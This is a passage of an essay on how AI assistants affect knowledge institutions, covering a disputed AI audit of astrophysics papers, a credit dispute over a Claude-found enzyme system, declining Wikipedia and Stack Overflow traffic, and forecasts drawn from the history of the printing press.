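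An AI checker without a kernel is another fallible reader. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer posted the results of Claude Opus 5.5's audit of astrophysics papers, which listed 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that Claude had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism but checked only 659 in detail. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at several of the supposed errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a claim that galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim generous but supported by evidence, and the AI's correction relied on a calibration method that the field generally avoids.

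Torrey examined only a few cases, so his review doesn't give an error rate for the whole list. Some of the other items may be real mistakes. But the audit left experts with hundreds of alleged mistakes to check by hand, whereas checking them with Lean's kernel would have given everybody the same results.

### Who found the repeats first

Proof checkers don't record who had an idea first. A dispute over credit began in September 2026, after Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes, was first known as an unexplained pattern of repeats in the DNA of bacteria. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports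 on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). In viruses that infect bacteria, one known enzyme had a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside it. Nobody yet knows what this system does.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) relays what Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told *The New York Times*. He said his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. He told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying and said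 he could not prove it. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Its announcement had acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme. According to the company's technical report, the agents searched without human intervention, but its scientists directed the later analysis. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers already knew about these systems. Others objected to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*,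 cites a biologist's view that spotting an odd cluster is often the easy part and the discovery lies in finding out what it does.

Dated files could show who saw the repeats first, the kind of question the Royal Society's register was meant to settle. It is harder to establish whether Mestre's work influenced Claude, and the similarity between the two findings is weak evidence that it did. Babbage could infer copying because the logarithm tables shared arbitrary mistakes, but two teams studying the same viruses will find the same repeats independently if the repeats are real. Only Anthropic's training and access records could settle the question. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

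### The institutions that supply the checks

Audits, citations and AI fact-checks depend on people who write and correct the sources, and those people are losing readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall partly to AI answers and search engines that give information without sending people to the site. Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers. A 2025 study found that after ChatGPT's launch, views and edits fell more for new, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers than for other articles.

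Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in January 2026. Media executives the institute surveyed expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% within three years.

Question-and-answer sites have declined most. Programmers posted fewer than 4,000 questions on Stack Overflow in December 2025, down from more than 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014. Questions had been declining before ChatGPT, partly because many newcomers found the site unwelcoming, so assistants are not the whole cause. But programmers who ask an assistant in a private chat instead of posting publicly on Stack Overflow lose the chance that a passing expert will correct the answer.

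Payments from AI companies are replacing some of the income that their sources have lost. In January 2026 Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for fast, reliable access to its articles, and several news publishers have sold licences to AI developers. This money can support servers and reporters' salaries, but it is less clear whether it can make up for the loss of readers who used to notice and fix mistakes.

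### No public record of the answers

Anyone can still look up the misprint in the Wicked Bible, but nobody outside the AI companies can look up the answers that AI assistants gave people last week. Audits such as the EBU's cover only a tiny sample.

Conversations with AI assistants contain medical and personal secrets, so publishing them all would do more harm than good, but anonymous samples are possible. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers' lawyers received those records, but the public has no similar access.

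A library could build a public record of AI assistants' answers without using anyone's conversations. Asking five assistants the same 1,000 questions ten times each would produce 50,000 answers, fewer than Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected in their July 2026 study. Repeating this weekly and keeping the results would show when an answer changed and give critics a dated text to cite, but it would miss personalized answers.

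## How forecasts based on the printing press have fared

AI companies, regulators and volunteers are building these checks without knowing how assistants will change knowledge in the long run, and many people look to the printing press for an answer. People also did this when television and the internet were new, so we can compare some of their forecasts with what happened.

### McLuhan and the "Gutenberg parenthesis"

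The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan made the best-known early forecast in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962). He believed that print had taught people to read silently and alone, which made them more individualistic, and that radio and television would revive the shared, spoken culture that came before print. The American scholar Walter Ong later called this new spoken culture "secondary orality" because it still depended on writing.

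McLuhan was right that electronic media would let people everywhere follow the same events at once. But people did not write less. E-mail soon became the main use of ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and people with phones now write to each other all day. A follower of McLuhan could answer that text messages are a kind of talk, but then the forecast would fit both more speech and more writing, which would make it hard to test.

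In 2007 the Danish scholar Lars Ole Sauerberg described the five centuries of print as a "Gutenberg parenthesis", an interruption between two periods in which texts were fluid and collective. The American journalism professor Jeff Jarvis used the phrase as a book title. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he pointed out that forms of writing specific to print, such as Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novel and the newspaper, appeared only around 1600. He doubts that regulation is the right response to AI and wants historians, anthropologists and ethicists to help judge it.

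AI assistants' answers change, which fits the idea of a return to fluid texts. But print did not replace speech, and preachers read Luther's pamphlets aloud. A villager who heard a story could also correct the teller in front of the other listeners, whereas a user usually reads an assistant's answer alone.

### Dewar's forecast for the internet

James Dewar, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, made more testable forecasts in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998). He reasoned that the press was the first technology to let one person address many, and that networked computers were the first to let many address many. Because print had transformed Europe, he expected the internet to have effects as large. He also expected the unintended consequences to outweigh the intended ones, and the full effects to take decades to appear. He called the argument "speculation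 of the highest order".

Dewar expected half of American households to have a computer and 30% to be online in 2010, up from 28% and 11% when he wrote. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Exploring the Digital Nation* (2011), the actual figures were 77% and 71%. He had deliberately chosen low numbers to show that his argument did not need rapid growth. He also noted that the whole world would be online before 2010 if growth continued at the same rate, but he rightly distrusted that projection. Only about 30% of people were online in 2010.

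He expected White, Asian, wealthy and college-educated households to be ahead, and compared them to the elite who had owned most early books. He was right about who would be ahead. Price (2011), in *New Government Report Looks at Broadband Adoption in U.S.*, reports that 93% of households with incomes above $100,000 had broadband in 2010, compared with 43% of those below $25,000. But broadband was already too common among the poorest households for the comparison with an elite to hold.

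| Dewar's forecast or advice | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of US households online in 2010 | Recent growth, cautiously extended | Far too low |
| Richer households ahead | Ownership figures of the time | Right |
| Reference works that many people write and constantly update | Online discussion groups | Right |
| Copyright will not work online | The ease of digital copying | Mostly wrong |
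| Unintended consequences will dominate | Print and the early internet | Plausible, but too vague to score |
| Full effects will take decades to appear | Print | Too early to judge |
| Countries that regulate least will gain most | Print | Doubtful |

His best forecast came from watching Usenet, a system of online discussion groups whose members compiled answers to common questions and revised them together. Usenet later lost most of its users, but Wikipedia, which began in 2001, works in much the same way.

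Dewar followed the internet campaigner John Perry Barlow, who thought copyright had worked because books were hard to make. Digital copying did hurt publishers, and American record companies lost about half their revenue in the fifteen years after 1999. But revenue recovered once streaming services made legal music cheap and convenient, and publishers are now using copyright law against OpenAI. Barlow also expected encryption to protect creative work, and most streaming services do use it.

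Dewar advised leaving the internet unregulated because he had concluded that the countries that regulated printing least gained the most. He contrasted Dutch printers, who published science that Catholic censors suppressed elsewhere, with Islamic empires, which kept the press out for centuries and fell behind.

Some evidence supports Dewar, such as the fall in German book prices when another printer entered a town. But Newton's *Principia* appeared in England in 1687, with a licence from the president of the Royal Society, even though England confined most printing to London and required licences for much of the period. Dewar also thought that the thousands of Chinese characters had made large-scale printing impractical. They were a problem for movable type, but Chinese publishers built a large trade with carved blocks.

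The internet's history doesn't settle the matter either. The United States largely left websites alone, and most of the biggest internet companies are American. China censored the internet heavily, yet its economy grew several-fold, and Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek now compete with American ones. Blocking foreign rivals may have helped some of them.

### Forecasts for AI

Former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher used the printing press mainly as a contrast to AI in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023. They wrote that print spread human thought while AI distils it. In their view, Enlightenment science advanced in steps that people could test and teach, whereas AI would produce knowledge that people did not understand.

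The three men expected a few companies to control the largest models and users to trust fluent answers too readily. They also thought that breakthroughs on old scientific problems had become probable. These forecasts have held up well, most clearly in the mathematical results of 2026. But they were based on the cost and workings of language models and drew very little on the history of print.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, drew nearly the opposite policy lesson from Dewar's. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he argues that printing mattered most for its secondary effects, such as the Reformation. He wants governments to supervise AI's effects through audits and new expert agencies, because nobody can control thousands of freely available models. His precedent is Pope Leo X's 1515 order that printers get the Church's approval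 for every book. The order did not stop Luther's pamphlets, and Wheeler calls it "ham-handed", but he thinks it shows why governments regulate a technology's effects when they can't control the technology itself.

Dewar and Wheeler agree that the press escaped control, and both discuss Church censorship. Dewar concludes that governments should hold back and Wheeler that they should act, so their advice must depend mostly on something other than the history of print.

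The historian Ada Palmer is more hopeful than either. In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), she writes that spreading the means of expression "always aids the democratization of power". "Always" is too strong, because in Germany princes gained much of the authority the pope lost. She also stresses that disruption harms people such as scribes and typists, and that societies now know how to build safety nets for them. She expects AI's effects to come faster than print's.

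### How long print took

Palmer attributes print's slow start to printers having no way to distribute what they made. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said that printing became profitable once printers in Venice could give ten copies of a book to each of thirty ship captains bound for different cities. Book fairs came next, where a printer could arrive with a thousand copies of one book and leave with five copies each of 200 others.

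By her account, printing took about forty years to become profitable. Pamphlets followed in the 1510s and newspapers later. She considers this one long revolution, in which new uses of the same technology kept disrupting Europe for 150 years. She likewise sees the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and AI as successive uses of the computer.

Her account of printing's beginnings is too bleak. She said that Gutenberg sold seven of his 300 Bibles and that the business that took over his press also failed. But Enea Silvio Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II, wrote in March 1455 that there were 158 or 180 copies and that all had buyers. Gutenberg did lose his equipment to his financier, Johann Fust, but Fust's firm did well. Still, many other early printers went bankrupt, so forty years is a reasonable rough figure for the trade as a whole.

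| Stage | Date | Years from 1450 or from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Presses in 110 European towns | 1480 | 30 |
| Printing generally pays | 1490s | About 40 |
| Pamphlets carry news and religious argument | 1510s | 60 to 70 |
| First printed newspaper, in Strasbourg | 1605 | 155 |
| 900 million weekly ChatGPT users | February 2026 | 3.2 |
| More than a billion active users of OpenAI's products | July 2026 | 3.7 |
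| More than 100 million paying ChatGPT users | December 2026 | 4.0 |

The figures for February and July come from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The number of paying users comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI counts some people twice, but ChatGPT grew fast even for the internet. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

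AI assistants avoided print's distribution problem and spread quickly because most of their users already had a phone or computer with an internet connection. Print's first forty years therefore have no real counterpart, and the speed of adoption is weak evidence of how soon the deeper effects will come. Subscriptions show that people will pay, as Gutenberg's customers did, but not that the companies earn more than they spend.

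The starting point for the comparison is also unclear. If ChatGPT corresponds to Gutenberg's press, December 2026 matches 1454, before anyone had finished printing a Bible. If the revolution began with ARPANET in 1969, it matches 1507, and if it began with the ENIAC computer in 1946, it matches 1530, when Luther's works were widespread. Palmer's idea of one long digital revolution favours 1507 or 1530. Forecasters can get almost any prediction about what comes next by choosing a different starting point.

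### If institutions are needed sooner

Some remedies for the problems of print took generations. The London printers' charter took 81 years, and the Royal Society's written reports took 167. Luther's Theses came 67 years after 1450. If AI assistants caused an upheaval comparable to the Reformation ten years after ChatGPT's launch, and remedies sped up in proportion, they would arrive after about 12 and 25 years.

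Governments and companies can sometimes move faster than that. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, though officials had begun drafting it before the launch and had to add rules for general-purpose models. Some of print's delays came from a lack of incentive, as at the Royal Society, so making developers bear more of the cost of wrong answers could shorten the wait.

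Other delays are harder to shorten, because people first have to learn which failures matter. Leo X's licensing of books came early but targeted heresy, when most faulty books contained ordinary mistakes. The introduction to Palmer's interview describes a later case in which censors raiding an illegal bookshop in eighteenth-century France ignored Voltaire, Rousseau and the *Encyclopédie* but were horrified by religious tracts on the Trinity. A regulator who acts quickly on AI could also target the wrong failures, so early rules should be easy to change.

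### Objections to the method

People who forecast from print have usually chosen it because it was so important. In *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, Dewar and the communications scholar Peng Hwa Ang acknowledge that others had compared the internet to radio, the telephone, television and the video recorder. They prefer print partly because policy would matter so much if the internet had anything like its impact. That is a good reason to prepare, but not evidence that the impact will be as large. In an earlier paper, from 1998, Dewar mentions that amateur radio in the 1920s and citizens' band radio in the 1970s also let many people communicate with many others, and that neither changed society much. A fair test of forecasts based on print would include such cases.

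Hindsight makes the effects of print look more predictable than they were. Eisenstein thought the new ways of seeing the world that print brought took a century to become visible, so an observer in 1500 would mostly have seen familiar books at lower prices. Historians can connect the press to the Scientific Revolution because they know it followed. Dewar also let his parallels contradict each other, since print had encouraged both bigotry and tolerance. This was fair to the history, but it means almost any outcome would fit them.

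The effects of the press are also hard to separate from those of cheap paper, growing trade, religious conflict and divided government. *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a blog post aimed at Schmidt and others, objects to treating the press as the cause. Petrarch's revival of classical learning, for instance, began a century before Gutenberg. Korea had metal type by the thirteenth century and an alphabet from 1446, but no Reformation or Scientific Revolution. Dewar attributes this to Korean scholars' attachment to Chinese characters, which implies that the press was not enough.

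Finally, an AI assistant generates new content, whereas a printing press only copies it. Dewar's parallels concern how people preserve, find, own and learn existing knowledge, so they gave no reason to expect that a machine would settle an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture.

### Forecasts that survive the objections

These objections rule out using print to predict dates, the size of AI's effects, or which groups will gain. Conditional forecasts do better if they name a mechanism that print and AI share. For example, if many texts draw on one source, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. That forecast doesn't depend on what caused the Renaissance, and researchers can test it on language models, as Kim and colleagues did.

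A single counterexample from the history of print can also refute a sweeping claim. Cheap printed books did not bring down the established authorities in Ming China, which counts against the claim that cheap information always does so.

Dewar's advice to experiment and watch for unintended consequences has held up better than his advice on regulation, because following it doesn't require knowing what will happen. He admired how internet engineers tried proposed standards on the live network and soon found out which ones worked. AI companies can similarly test a new version on some of their users, but they usually keep the results private, whereas the internet engineers worked in public.
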